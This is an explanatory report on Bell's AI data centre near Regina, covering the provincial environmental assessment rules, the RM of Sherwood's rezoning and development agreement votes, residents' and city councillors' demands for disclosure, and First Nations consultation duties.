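The Act bars anyone from proceeding with a development before the minister approves it, apart from feasibility studies and work needed to comply with the Act. It doesn't define "proceed", but the Provincial Auditor takes it to cover construction as well as operation. The ministry's guidelines are consistent with that reading. They let a developer arrange financing, hire staff and order equipment before approval, but the only site work they mention is work with negligible impacts, such as posting signs. The RM's rezoning vote in November doesn't change this, because a development needs the minister's approval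 whatever a municipality has permitted.

Bell's wording may just be careless. Bell also promises on its information page not to start building the expansion until it has all approvals and a tenant. That promise is stricter than "before operations" and fits the law better.

The assessment could still be narrower than people expect, because Bell could argue that only the power station is a development and that the new data halls, like the first ones, are not. If the minister agreed, Bell could start on the halls while officials were still reviewing the power station. The guidelines make this harder to justify, because under them developers should judge an expansion afresh even if the original project had no assessment. The ministry also expects environmental impact statements to cover cumulative effects, including those of existing projects nearby and of facilities such as pipelines and transmission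 lines. A proper assessment of the expansion should therefore include the first phase, though by then it would be too late to change much about that phase.

A federal review is also possible. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada turned down the requests about the first phase because construction had substantially begun, and that reason doesn't yet apply to the expansion. The agency's registry already lists SaskPower's 370 MW Aspen gas plant, so Bell's much larger power station could well attract federal attention.

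By early December 2026, no public notice, technical proposal or impact statement for the expansion was easy to find. Bell may have applied already, since the ministry has taken up to six months to tell the public about other projects. If the process takes the usual year or more, a December 2026 application would lead to a decision at the end of 2027 at the earliest. Bell wants to start construction in 2027, so it will probably have to delay the new buildings, get an unusually fast decision or persuade the minister that they don't need an assessment.

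## How the RM of Sherwood approved the site

The province did not assess the first phase, so residents' main chance to influence it was through the RM of Sherwood council. The council had to rezone the land and then approve a development agreement with Bell, and it did both within three months.

### Rezoning the first 160 acres

A Saskatchewan council votes on a bylaw three times, and each vote is called a reading. According to Bell, the council gave the rezoning bylaw its first reading on 19 January. On 9 February it held a public hearing and then passed the second and third readings unanimously.

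The applicant asked the council to allow a data centre and "other commercial/industrial uses" on the land, according to The Energy Mag. Early news reports on the application give the floor area of the buildings but not how many megawatts they would use, so it is unclear whether the council knew the campus's power demand when it rezoned the land.

The applicant's name is uncertain. 620 CKRM gave it as 102226744 Saskatchewan Ltd., while The Energy Mag gave it as 1059 Saskatchewan Ltd. Bell may have used two companies, or one outlet may have made a mistake.

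Doug McKell, whose great-grandfather homesteaded in the area in 1883, told CJME that he first heard of the project in January, when the application reached the council. He and his neighbours therefore had about three weeks' notice of the hearing. Most people in Regina heard of the plan only after the vote.

McKell spoke for seven families who live next to the site. They did not oppose the data centre but wanted binding conditions on noise, lighting, drainage, groundwater and roads. They sent the RM one request on 29 January and another on 8 February, the day before the hearing, according to Global News' *Bell holds closed-door meeting with Saskatchewan landowners over AI data centre* (2026). The RM posted only the January request on its website. Minutes of the hearing are hard to find, so it is unclear who spoke.

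The design changed after the vote. In February the applicant planned to store water in private cisterns, CJME reported, but by April it planned to connect to Regina's water supply. The change matters little because the site uses so little water, but it shows how much was still unsettled when the council changed the zoning. The council had left the details to the development agreement, so the neighbours had to wait until that stage for answers.

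### Unanswered letters and four resignations

On 23 February the council agreed to mail affected landowners a notice 14 days before discussing the agreement. The notice helped the nearest neighbours, but people in Regina still had to follow the RM's website or the news.

The families sent two more requests, on 17 February and 4 March, and the RM posted neither. McKell told CJME that the council had refused three times to put a motion about their concerns on record. On 25 February, with three letters unanswered, he and others complained to the provincial ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies. The outcome of that complaint is hard to find.

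The council's agenda for 16 March included the complaint and the council's code of ethics. By 18 March the reeve, the deputy reeve and two other councillors had resigned without giving a reason. Nobody has confirmed that the resignations were connected with the complaint, and CJME reported no indication of a link with the data centre. Bell denies that the province replaced the four for opposing the project. The old council had passed the rezoning unanimously, which supports Bell's denial.

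On 2 April, 18 days before the vote, the RM posted a summary of the proposed agreement. Doug Randell, the consultant who signed it, called the data centre a "low-impact, high-value form of development" and spent several paragraphs on its benefits, CJME reported. The summary covered most of the families' concerns, but they had written to the RM that "a good faith process is not the same as a binding obligation," and they wanted measurable commitments with penalties.

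On 10 April, the province filled the empty seats, appointing Ray Orb, a former president of the Saskatchewan Association of Rural Municipalities, as interim reeve and Mitch Huber, Donna Strudwick and Judy Harwood as interim councillors. Four days later, the council and Bell met the families in private. Nobody made any commitments, but McKell left feeling that the new members had listened.

### The meeting of 20 April

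The council met on the evening of Monday 20 April, two days after the rally at the legislature. Because its chamber was small, the RM admitted only registered delegates and a few journalists. Everyone else was supposed to watch online, but the stream began without sound, which Orb later linked to problems with SaskTel. CJME counted at least 60 protesters outside before the meeting, and Global News counted around 100. A few minutes into the meeting, the council asked someone to call the police because of the noise.

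Dan Rink, then president of Bell AI Fabric, presented the project, and McKell spoke for the landowners, who had submitted 42 questions. McKell said that 20 now had answers, that the group had withdrawn another 20, and that two issues remained. The group wanted Bell to monitor two more wells and to explain in writing how it would measure low-frequency hum, which ordinary soundproofing often fails to block. Rink agreed at the meeting to monitor the wells, and afterward he promised to deal with the hum too.

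Just before the vote, two other delegates asked to speak. They had registered but had not made a separate formal request to speak, and the council voted against hearing them. One accused the council of "avoiding every single person outside of this room" and left. The other, from George Gordon First Nation, submitted written concerns about consultation. The council then approved the agreement, less than an hour after the meeting began.

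Orb said the landowners had been "actually very happy" and had agreed to everything except the two outstanding points. Their view deserves weight because they live closest to the noise and runoff. But seven families could not speak for Regina's neighbourhoods or the First Nation, and the council turned away two people who might have raised other concerns. As the landowners left, some protesters accused them of taking money from Bell, an accusation McKell called "absolutely ridiculous".

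Orb saw no conflict of interest in the appointed members voting, since provincial law lets the minister fill vacancies. Bell points out that the three remaining elected councillors also voted in favour, so the appointees did not outvote them. However, the council could not have met without the appointees.

Global News reported that the rezoning took 21 days and the agreement 19. Andrew Sancton, a professor of municipal politics at the University of Western Ontario, said he was "not familiar with anything remotely being approved that quickly". Rink answered that rural areas and small towns often move fast, and that Bell had built just as quickly in Merritt, British Columbia. Speed alone doesn't make the approval improper, but a small municipality probably has few staff to check a developer's plans, which is a good reason to take longer over a project this large.

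The agreement allows disputes between the RM and Bell to go to arbitration, 620 CKRM reported. The RM's administration, not the council, was to approve the development permit, so this was probably the last council vote on the first phase. The RM also has a financial interest in the project. Bell estimates the full campus will add $8 million to the RM's "long-term property-tax base", though it is unclear whether that means $8 million in tax each year.

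Bell Canada dates the first site work to 21 April, but Global News reported that heavy equipment was moving large piles of dirt there on 20 April, hours before the vote. It is unclear who was operating the equipment or whether the work needed the council's approval.

Bell had to fund baseline tests of wells within 1.6 km before disturbing any ground, according to a CTV News summary on Ground News' *Water, Environmental, Noise Provisions Part of Data Centre Agreement*. On the night of the vote, Rink said well testing would continue over the next week. Bell therefore probably tested some wells, perhaps including the two it had just agreed to add, after crews had started clearing the land.

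### Rezoning another 895 acres

After the April meeting, Orb promised better communication with the public. In July the RM advertised for outside help with this, Oldhues (2026) reported in *RM of Sherwood looks to improve public engagement after communication concerns*. The council held its next major meeting on the data centre online, on the morning of Wednesday 7 October, two weeks after protesters disrupted a meeting at the RM office.

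The council considered two bylaws. One would rezone 895 acres (362 hectares) from agricultural to light industrial, and the other would add Bell's plans to the Official Community Plan, which guides how the RM uses its land. Reports of the vote are hard to find, but both bylaws must have passed first reading, since they went on to a public hearing.

| | First phase | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Land | About 160 acres | 895 acres |
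| Official announcement | 16 March, after the rezoning | 14 September, before the rezoning |
| First reading | 19 January | 7 October |
| Hearing and final vote | 9 February | 5 November |
| Time from first reading to final vote | 21 days | 29 days |
| Council | No appointed members | Four of seven members appointed |
| Development agreement | Approved 20 April | Still needed |

Residents had much more warning this time. They learned of the expansion more than seven weeks before the final vote, though they had only four weeks to study the site plan.

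The new land lies east and south of the original site and reaches the Highway 1 bypass. Smith reported that, according to the RM's administration, the only way in would be a road from the original site.

Bell is buying far more land than it seems to need. If each new building took up as much land as one in the original six-building plan, nine would need about 240 acres. At the first phase's ratio of land to power, 900 MW would need 480 acres. Bell says that a large portion of the land will stay cropland and that the farm families can keep farming it under a lease. But the council rezoned all 895 acres, so Bell probably wouldn't need another rezoning to build on the rest later.

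### The hearing and vote of 5 November

The council held the public hearing on Thursday 5 November and passed both bylaws unanimously the same day. Protesters gathered outside the RM office during the vote. Blake, drawing partly on CTV News, reported that residents and First Nations representatives at the hearing raised concerns about consultation and the environment. A fuller account of their remarks, or of the council's answers, is hard to find. Unlike the two delegates in April, they got to speak, but the same-day vote left no time to investigate their concerns.

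Councillor Kevin Chekay stepped aside from the vote because he owns part of the land Bell intends to buy. Bell has signed purchase agreements for the land, but they take effect only if the RM rezones it and the province's Farm Land Security Board approves. Chekay's sale therefore depended on the council's vote, so he was right to step aside.

It is unclear how much of the land he owns, what Bell would pay for it, or when he agreed to sell. Without that date, nobody can tell whether he had a financial interest in the project when the council voted on the first phase.

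Chekay was one of the council's three elected members, so his recusal also left only six people who could vote, four of them appointed by the province. The appointees' terms were about to end because the RM was holding an election on Monday 9 November. None of the four was running, according to the candidate list in *Three acclamations, two contested seats in RM of Sherwood elections* (Cairns, 2026).

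The NDP objected to this timing while the council was still meeting. According to Cairns, Erika Ritchie, its government relations critic, told reporters that a council "largely" appointed by the government was preparing the way for the next decisions on the data centre. She complained of "a lack of accountability and transparency all along". Replies from the RM and the provincial government on the timing are hard to find.

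Ritchie had a good case for waiting. Bell still needed an environmental assessment and a tenant, and did not plan to start building until 2027, so a delay of a few weeks would probably have done the company little harm. Advance voting took place on 3 November, so some people voted before they knew what the council would decide. Nominations had closed in the same week as the online meeting, so anyone who wanted to run after seeing the site plan had little time to enter.

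An elected council might still have made the same decision. The previous one had approved the first rezoning unanimously, and only two of the five open seats were contested. The new reeve, Carl Husum, and councillors Christopher Reynolds and Jeff Poissant ran unopposed. Their views on the data centre are hard to find, as are the results in the other two divisions. In Robert's view, the timing itself was the problem, because the election came only after the council had decided.

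Hudes reported that on the day of the hearing, Bibic spoke of easing tensions over the expansion and stressed its economic benefits for the surrounding community. Bell tells residents on its information page that the expansion is not a "done deal".

### What Bell still needs

The November vote changed what Bell may use the land for, but Bell cannot start building yet. It is unclear whether the province must also approve Sherwood's bylaws. R.M. of Edenwold's *Bylaw No. 2026-23* (2026), from another Saskatchewan municipality, specified that a rezoning would take effect only once the Ministry of Government Relations approved it. If the same applies to Sherwood, the ministry that announced the interim council's appointments would also rule on that council's decision.

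Bell can't complete the land purchase without consent from the Farm Land Security Board, which enforces Saskatchewan's limits on who can own farm land. Bell probably needs this consent because the rules strictly limit foreign ownership and BCE's shares trade in New York as well as Toronto. By early December, no decision from the board was easy to find.

The expansion also needs its own development agreement, which gives the new council its best chance to influence the project. The council could set a stricter noise limit, make closed-loop cooling binding or require well tests long before any digging. Refusing the project outright may be harder. In Saskatchewan, a municipality normally has to approve a use that its zoning permits if the plans meet the rules, but it can refuse a use that the zoning lists as discretionary. It is unclear which category data centres fall into, but the RM left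 the first phase's permit to its staff, which suggests that they are a permitted use.

Further technical reviews, the provincial environmental assessment and a signed agreement with a tenant are also still to come. As of early December, Bell had not announced a tenant, and no further RM council decision on the expansion was easy to find.

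## What protesters asked the city and the province to disclose, and what they got

The marchers gathered outside Regina's city hall on 3 October, eleven days before the city council was due to vote on a motion to find out more about the data centre. Four councillors had given notice of the motion within a week of Bell announcing the expansion. The march took its date from a wider day of protest, so the timing may be a coincidence. But the coming vote gave people a practical reason to go to city hall, even though the city had no say over the zoning.

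### What "transparency" meant

A list of the marchers' demands is hard to find, and Chiong reported only a general call for transparency. What residents, councillors and opposition politicians asked for between September and November gives a better idea of what the word covered. They wanted different things:

- information about the campus's effects on Regina, the gas-fired power station, the contracts and the lack of an environmental assessment
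- consultation, such as town halls, before Bell built any more
- a pause in construction to allow time for that consultation
- cancellation of the project, which the titles of both Change.org petitions had called for since February.

Strictly speaking, only the request for information is about disclosure. Bell and the governments could publish every document they have and still build all 1.2 GW. People tended to make the requests together because they wanted the information while it could still affect a decision.

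Some people also wanted to watch the decisions being made. The RM of Sherwood kept protesters, including Koby Schwab, outside on 20 April while its council approved the development agreement. "This was supposed to be a public meeting," Schwab told 620 CKRM. The station also mentioned a petition for a referendum, but it is unclear how many people signed it or what came of it. The RM has since improved access by holding its October meeting online and letting residents speak at the November hearing.

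The seven families next to the site wanted more specific information. In April they complained to the RM council that their concerns "have been deferred, reduced, or ignored", according to Global News. Within a week they had answers to many of their questions. They had sent a written list of questions and met Bell in person, while most people in Regina had no way to do either.

### What the city already knew

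Sarah Turnbull, the councillor for Ward 5, led the effort to get information through the city. She said nobody from the provincial government or the project had come to the city or its council to talk about it, Schick (2026) reported on 17 September in *Regina city councillor wants more detail about Bell AI data centre*. Turnbull thought the expansion could affect air quality, roads, noise and groundwater, but didn't know how much. "I would know more had they consulted with the city or anyone here," she said.

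A week later, after posting her questions on social media, Turnbull had learned that Bell had consulted Mayor Chad Bachynski and members of the city administration, according to Smith (2026) in *Regina council expecting updates from Bell on expanded AI data centre*. Bell had also offered to meet the council and answer questions. City hall may therefore already have had at least some of the missing information, but it is unclear when Bell spoke to the mayor, what it told him, or why other councillors didn't know.

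City staff had also dealt with the project in January, when the RM wanted to waive the concept plan requirement. The city agreed, according to CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel that Bell Media also owns. The Energy Mag dates the city's reply to 26 January, a week after the RM council gave the rezoning first reading and two weeks before the hearing.

A concept plan normally shows how roads, pipes, drainage and buildings will fit together on a site. It would have covered part of what Turnbull asked for eight months later. The city gave up an early chance to see those details when it agreed to the waiver, although it is unclear whether the RM would have had to heed an objection.

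The staff may have had little reason to worry at the time, because the application described the first phase as one 90,000-square-foot building and didn't name Bell. It is harder to explain why the city didn't look again after March, when Bell announced a 300 MW data centre.

Without asking anyone outside city hall, the city could therefore disclose the January letter and the reasons for it, the dates and subjects of Bell's talks with the mayor, and any correspondence about connecting the campus to the city's water mains. It is unclear whether the city has published any of these.

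### The council meeting of 14 October

Turnbull submitted the notice of motion with Victoria Flores, Shobna Radons and Shanon Zachidniak, who had called for a delay in April. According to Smith, it asked for:

- a report from the administration that defined the city's role in the project and assessed the effects on the city
- continued consultation with the province
- a full report on the results of an environmental impact assessment.

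The administration's report was to cover the demand on Regina's water supply, the effects on its infrastructure, air quality and emissions, stormwater and the watershed, predicted noise, and local ecosystems (Olecko, 2026, *Regina councillor raises concerns about Bell's data centre expansion*). The motion did not ask anyone to pause or cancel the project.

Turnbull told Olecko that residents felt left out of the decision "by leaders who don't have any stakes in Regina". The complaint has some basis, since people in Regina can't vote for the RM council and the governing Saskatchewan Party won no seats in the city at the 2024 provincial election. Still, the provincial government answers to the whole province, and its ministers would say that a large new taxpayer next to the capital benefits Regina too.

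The council debated the motion on Wednesday 14 October for nearly seven and a half hours. Conroy reported that it heard from residents, industry representatives and Bell executives. Global News' *Regina City Council debates concerns and involvement in Bell’s AI Data Centre* (2026) adds that experts and the president of Bell AI Fabric spoke. The RM council, which had the power to reject the development agreement, had taken less than an hour to approve it in April.

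Much of the debate was about what Regina could do about a development outside its limits, and whether the public knew enough about the consequences. Supporters described a major economic opportunity, while critics said questions about water, power and long-term environmental risks were unanswered. Taya Triffo, an organiser with No Data Centres on Treaty Land, rejected the idea that opponents were answering them with misinformation. "We're just trying to get some basic questions answered," Triffo said.

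The questions from Triffo's group are reasonable, even though the group opposes the data centre and better answers might not change its members' minds. A resident who welcomed the project would also want to know how loud it will be.

The motion passed 5–4. Regina's council has eleven members, the mayor and ten ward councillors, so two did not vote. If all four sponsors supported the motion, they needed only one more vote, and a single switch would have defeated it. A breakdown of the vote and the councillors' individual reasons are hard to find, but a local broadcaster's video of the meeting could provide them.

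The result doesn't show how many councillors were for or against the data centre. A councillor could support the expansion and still want to know how it would affect the city's pipes, or dislike it but think that a report would waste staff time because the city couldn't change the outcome.

The final wording of the motion is also hard to find, and councillors may have amended it during the debate. Conroy and Global News both describe a request for more information about the project's effects, which matches the first item in the notice. It is unclear whether councillors kept the requests about the province and the environmental assessment.

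It is also unclear whether the administration had delivered a report by early December. The RM council rezoned the land for the expansion 22 days after the city's vote, so a report would have had to come quickly to influence that decision. A report could still be useful for the expansion's development agreement and environmental assessment.

### What a city report could find out

The site is diagonally across from Regina's southern boundary, but the city's zoning and noise bylaws apply only inside that boundary. The city controls its own water mains and roads and can comment on a neighbour's plans, but its staff would have to get most other information from someone else.

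| Topic in the notice of motion | Who probably has the details |
|---|---|
| Water supply | The city, once Bell says how much it needs |
| Roads and other infrastructure | The city for its own roads; the RM for its road agreement with Bell |
| Air quality and emissions | Bell and its power station partner |
| Stormwater and the watershed | The RM and the provincial Water Security Agency |
| Noise | The RM and Bell |
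| Local ecosystems | Unclear, because the first phase had no provincial assessment |

The RM is probably the most useful source. Its draft agreement required Bell to submit record drawings of what it built, as well as the drainage plan and the acoustic assessments, 620 CKRM reported. The RM also has to inspect Bell's improvements within 14 days of a request. The first acoustic assessment should exist by now, and the RM could give the city a copy. Readers can't tell from the summary the RM posted in April whether an engineer's assumptions are sound.

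Air quality is likely to be the hardest topic. Turnbull told Smith that the province had removed some regulations on natural gas plants, so operators no longer had to report some emissions. It is unclear which rules she meant. Federal rules require any facility that emits at least 10,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to report them, and the power station for the expansion could emit nearly 300 times that amount. But those figures would come out only after the plant had started running, too late to inform the decision on whether to approve it.

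Turnbull also wanted to know where the power station would go. Bell has since written that it will be further from Regina, which should ease worries about the city's air. The gas-fired generators at the data centre matter more for Regina because they are closer. A useful city report would include how many hours a year Bell expects to run them.

There is no environmental impact assessment yet, so there is no full report to disclose. The city can ask the province to carry out an assessment, or ask for a role in it, but it can't order one.

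### The NDP's petition and the province's answers

Chiong reported that the NDP asked for a pause in construction, in a petition Beck launched on 15 September, because the government hadn't consulted local residents. CJME's headline that day instead described a call for a moratorium on data centres in general. The number of people who signed the petition is hard to find. As the opposition, the NDP couldn't force a pause, so the petition was mainly a way to pressure the government.

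Bell was building only the first phase, so a literal pause in construction would have stopped work on a data centre with signed tenants and a power contract. It would also have sent home a growing number of workers, which Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, put at more than 1,100 on 5 November, Hudes reported.

Pausing the expansion would have been much less disruptive, because the province could have held several months of public meetings before the planned start in 2027 without delaying any construction. The NDP's case would have been stronger if it had separated the two phases more clearly.

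The government defended the project mostly by describing its benefits. When he announced the expansion, Premier Scott Moe said Canadians could either build the infrastructure to keep their data in the country or leave it in other countries' hands. paNOW quoted him as saying, "We will protect what is ours." That is a reason to build data centres in Canada, but it doesn't explain why the people living near this one shouldn't hear about it first.

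Harrison used the site tour on 1 October to promote the project's progress. The opposition called that day for consultation before construction, Simes reported, but it was too late for that in the first phase.

Moe addressed consultation more directly after the march. When asked why there had been no town halls on the data centre, he asked why there would be any when other industrial projects in the province don't have them (Schick, 2026, *Moe defends lack of town halls on Regina AI data centre*). The story appeared on 22 October, eight days after the city council's vote.

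The first phase had neither an environmental assessment nor a town hall. The law doesn't require a town hall for every factory, and Moe has a point that a company can reasonably expect the same treatment as others. But Saskatchewan's larger industrial projects often go through an environmental assessment with a public comment period.

The scale also makes Moe's comparison less convincing. His government had called the expansion the largest private investment in Canada's history, so it could hardly treat the project as routine when people asked for a meeting. A few town halls would have taken little effort. Officials could have answered the simpler questions and learned which ones needed more work to answer, even if the meetings might not have changed many minds.

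The province did answer a more specific question, though slowly. In a letter, the environment minister gave a reason for not assessing the first phase but left out the analysis behind it.

### The memorandum, the power contract and access to information

The public would learn most about the province's commitments from the memorandum of understanding on the expansion and SaskPower's contract to supply the first phase, but the full text of either is hard to find. Bell and the province have described the memorandum's main points, but their summaries don't show whether the province promised anything in return, such as help with a pipeline, land or permits.

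The power contract is probably more important because SaskPower has to honour it. People could use the contract to check Bell's claim that the data centre will help limit rate increases. They would mainly need the price, the minimum amount of power Bell must pay for, and the terms for cutting the data centre's supply during a shortage.

SaskPower has an ordinary business reason to keep the price secret, because the next large customer would use a published price as a starting point for negotiations. That reason applies less well to the other terms, since SaskPower could disclose whether Bell has to pay for a minimum amount of power without disclosing the rate.

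Anyone can request these documents under Saskatchewan's freedom of information laws. One law covers the provincial government and its Crown corporations, and another covers local bodies such as the city and the RM. People can't use these laws to request records directly from Bell, because it is a private company, but they can ask a public body for the records Bell has given it.

A request for the memorandum would go to the Crown Investments Corporation or the Ministry of Trade and Export Development, the two bodies that, according to paNOW, receive data centre proposals under the province's framework. A request for the power contract would go to SaskPower.

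A public body normally has 30 days to answer a request, or longer if it has to consult a company about the company's confidential information. It can withhold trade secrets, commercial information that a company supplied in confidence, and information whose release would harm the government's economic interests. SaskPower would very likely use these exemptions to withhold the price. The province's information commissioner can review a refusal but can only recommend release, so an applicant may have to go to court.

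Environmental records should be easier to get because the law lets a public body release confidential business information if the public interest in health, safety or the environment clearly outweighs the harm to the company. This could help people obtain noise studies, drainage plans and the ministry's correspondence with Bell about an assessment. It is unclear whether anyone has filed a request for them.

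### Bell's answers

Olecko reported that Bell responded to the councillors' motion by saying that large projects work best when companies develop them "in partnership with the communities they affect". Its executives then answered questions at the October council meeting. But Bell seems to have spoken mostly at meetings held by others or in private, as it did with the landowners in April. Accounts of public sessions that Bell organised itself are hard to find.

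Bell's most detailed public answers are on its information page for Regina. By mid-November, it had responded there to many of the fears in the February petitions. In response to worries about light at night, it promised downward-facing lamps. It also promised to fund road upgrades for the project, keep construction traffic on set routes and control dust, under a road maintenance agreement with the RM.

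Some of the answers are good enough to settle a question. Bell's statements on cooling water and subsidies are specific and would embarrass the company if they were false.

Bell estimates that it and its partners will pay $3 billion in provincial sales tax "on the initial build". At the 6% rate, that is the tax on $50 billion, so Bell seems to have based its estimate on the cost of the whole campus. The first phase alone would bring in about $720 million on the same basis. The rest depends on tenants that Bell hasn't announced, and on all of the spending being taxable.

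Bell also writes that about 98% of its construction spending so far has involved no US-made goods, and that 80% of the workers are from Saskatchewan. These figures support its claim that local people benefit from the construction, but the spending figure probably leaves out the tenants' computing hardware.

The page ends with a long list of things AI can do, from detecting irregular heartbeats to helping farmers use less water. This may be a reply to the protesters who think the data centre is unnecessary, but Bell doesn't link any of these uses to the computers in Regina. The data centre's tenants and their customers will decide what most of those computers do.

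On the page, Bell gives no estimate of greenhouse gas emissions, no noise limit in decibels and no price for its electricity, and it doesn't name the power station's operator or location. Bell may not have chosen a location yet, but it should already have a good estimate of the noise from the first phase, because engineers need one to design sound barriers.

Bell promises to report to the province every year on its community investment and the project's economic benefits, but it doesn't say whether the reports will be public. If the province published them, people could compare the actual number of jobs with Bell's forecasts.

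Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation asked Bell in October for technical reports and approval records. Bell replied, but the First Nation said important technical information was still missing (Bamhour, 2026, *Sask. First Nation says Bell AI data centre answers fall short*).

On 5 November, the day of the RM's rezoning vote, Bibic told investment analysts on a call that Bell had to "address the concerns that are arising in some segments", but that people in and around Regina and the RM were "very supportive actually", Hudes reported. He also said Bell had signed on to the federal and provincial principles for responsible data centres.

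Bibic may be right that many people support the project. Opponents are more likely than supporters to march or speak at a meeting, and both RM councils voted for the project unanimously. But Hudes's report mentions no survey behind the claim, and a chief executive has reason to reassure investors. The city council's 5–4 vote suggests that the concerns go beyond a few small groups.

Saskatchewan's six principles are unlikely to produce much more disclosure. None of them covers public consultation or the release of documents, so Bell could follow them all without publishing anything new.

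### Demands and answers

The table is current to early December 2026. Some of the missing items may not exist yet, and others may be public but hard to find.

| Demand | Addressed to | Answer | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on the campus's effects on Regina | City administration | The council voted 5–4 to seek more information | The report |
| A say for the city, and contact with its council | Province and Bell | Bell consulted the mayor and staff, then spoke to the council | Dates and content of the earlier talks |
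| Results of an environmental assessment | Province | None for the first phase; Bell promises the necessary assessments for the expansion | Any published assessment |
| Reasons for not assessing the first phase | Environment minister | A letter that cited Bell's measures to reduce impacts | The analysis behind the decision |
| Location and emissions of the gas-fired power station | Bell and the province | "Further from Regina" | The location, the operator and an emissions estimate |
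| Terms of the power supply and the expansion | Province and SaskPower | Summaries of both deals | Full texts, the power price and any minimum payment |
| Technical reports and approval records | Bell | A partial reply to Standing Buffalo | Some of the technical information |
| Town halls | Province | Moe said other industrial projects don't have them | A public meeting held by the province |
| A pause in construction | Province | Work continued | A pause |
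| Cancellation | Province and the RM | The RM rezoned land for the expansion | Cancellation |

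## Consultation with First Nations

First Nations may have a legal right to be consulted about the data centre, unlike most of the people who asked for more information about it. On 2 October, the day before the march, the chief of Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation wrote to Bell for technical documents. Three days later, Carry the Kettle First Nation publicly called for a pause. George Gordon First Nation, which owns land next to the site, signed an agreement with Bell in March and supports the project.

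### What the duty requires

Section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. The Supreme Court of Canada derived the duty to consult from this section, mainly in a 2004 case brought by the Haida Nation of British Columbia. If a government knows, or should know, that a decision it is considering might harm a First Nation's Aboriginal or treaty rights, it has to consult that First Nation. The First Nation needs a credible claim to the rights but doesn't have to prove the claim in court first.

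The government must consult a First Nation more deeply when the First Nation's claim is stronger and the potential harm is more serious. If the claim is weak or the potential harm is minor, the government may only have to notify the First Nation, share information and discuss any concerns. If the claim is strong and the potential harm is serious, it may have to give the First Nation a formal role in the decision, explain the outcome in writing, and change the plan to reduce the harm, which is called accommodation.

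The duty to consult doesn't normally give a First Nation a veto. The main exception is land where a court has recognised Aboriginal title, a form of ownership based on occupation before the Crown claimed the land. On that land, the government needs the First Nation's consent or a strong justification for going ahead without it.

Only governments owe the duty to consult. They can leave some of the steps to a company, such as sending notices and holding meetings, but they remain responsible for whether the consultation was adequate. Bell can therefore refuse a First Nation's request without breaching the duty. Inadequate consultation could still affect Bell, however, because a court can cancel a government approval on that ground. In 2017, the Supreme Court cancelled a permit for seismic testing near the Inuit community of Clyde River for this reason.

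### Private farmland and municipal votes

The site is in Treaty 4 territory, which covers most of southern Saskatchewan. First Nations and the Crown first signed the treaty in 1874. It protects hunting, trapping and fishing, except on land the government has taken up for settlement or other purposes. On private land, the right to hunt generally survives only where the owner isn't visibly using the land in a way that conflicts with hunting. Bell's site was farmland on the edge of a city, so a claim to hunt there would probably be weak.

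A project on private land can still harm First Nations' rights elsewhere, for example by polluting groundwater or driving away wildlife. Alberta seems to take a narrower view. According to Ermineskin Cree Nation's *Comments on the IPD for Beacon AI Centers Heartland Project* (2026), the province's consultation office required no consultation on that data centre because the land was private and nobody had identified a traditional use of it. Blood Tribe's *Comments on the IPD for Beacon AI Centers Indus Project* (2026) describes the same reasoning for another data centre, and objects that nobody can rule out traditional use without asking the people who might use the land.

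The RM council may have had no constitutional duty to consult before its votes in February, April and November. British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled in 2012 that municipalities have no duty to consult of their own, partly because they lack the resources to do it. Saskatchewan's courts don't have to follow that ruling, but they would probably take it seriously. Leaving the zoning to a municipality doesn't remove the province's own duty, but to rely on that duty, a First Nation would have to point to a decision that the province itself made.

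There are several candidates. The last column of this table is a rough assessment, since no court has ruled on any of them.

| Decision | Who makes it | Does the duty to consult apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning and development agreements | RM of Sherwood | Probably not to the RM itself |
| Whether to require an environmental assessment | Environment minister | Possibly |
| Power supply for the first phase | SaskPower | Probably not, if it causes no new harm |
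| Gas pipeline for the first phase | SaskEnergy | Possibly, depending on the route |
| Drainage and wastewater approvals | Water Security Agency | Possibly, if they affect water that First Nations use |
| Approvals for the expansion's power station | Province | Probably, especially if it uses Crown land or river water |

SaskPower is in a similar position to BC Hydro, British Columbia's Crown electricity company, in a 2010 Supreme Court case. The court accepted that a Crown corporation can owe a duty to consult. But it upheld a finding that BC Hydro's agreement to buy power from an existing dam didn't trigger that duty, because the purchase would cause no new harm. SaskPower could make a similar argument about supplying Bell from existing plants, though the restarted coal units might weaken it.

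The expansion gives First Nations a stronger case than the first phase does. The province still has to make important decisions about it, and consultation could still change where the power station goes and how operators cool it.

### George Gordon's agreement with Bell

George Gordon First Nation bought land across the road from the site in 2019, according to *New AI Data Centre sparks concerns for member of George Gordon* (Raine, 2026). A Regina resident's request for a federal review, published by the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada (2026), described the First Nation's land directly north of the site as a treaty land entitlement holding. Under these agreements, governments compensate First Nations that never received all the reserve land they were promised, which can use the money to buy land. CKOM seems to have been mistaken when it reported in March that Bell would build on George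 Gordon's land.

The text of the memorandum of understanding between Bell and the First Nation is hard to find. According to CKOM, it focuses on contracts for Indigenous businesses, and training and jobs for Indigenous workers. Bell announced that it and George Gordon Developments, the First Nation's company, held the first meeting of a joint committee in April to work on these goals and on education partnerships with Saskatchewan colleges and universities. George Gordon Developments has also gained work providing site services. Published targets for the number of jobs or the value of contracts for the First Nation's members are also hard to find.

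The First Nation's leaders have been enthusiastic. Chief Shawn Longman told CKOM that when he first became chief, he wanted band members to be able to attend university classes remotely, and that he thought the data centre could improve their educational opportunities. Don Ross, who runs George Gordon Developments, called his people "an untapped labour resource" and saw the data centre as a way to get them into the trades.

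Ross also hoped communities could use the data centre's heat to produce steam power. That is unlikely, because the cooling liquid should stay well below boiling point. The heat would be more useful for warming nearby buildings or greenhouses. The Government of Saskatchewan listed heat reuse among the subjects Bell was discussing with the First Nation.

In Policy Options, Beveridge called the memorandum useful but noted that it gave George Gordon First Nation no ownership stake. He contrasted it with Cedar LNG, a gas export project in British Columbia in which the Haisla Nation owns 50.1%. An owner shares in the profits for as long as the project runs, while many construction contracts in Regina will end within a few years. But ownership carries risk, and a First Nation would have to find or borrow the money to invest.

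The memorandum doesn't replace the province's duty to consult. A company's agreement with a First Nation can help show that they have dealt with some of the possible harms. In a statement carried by Pipeline, George Gordon Developments mentioned respect for "our treaty rights, cultural protocols and environmental stewardship." But George Gordon can't consent for Standing Buffalo or Carry the Kettle.

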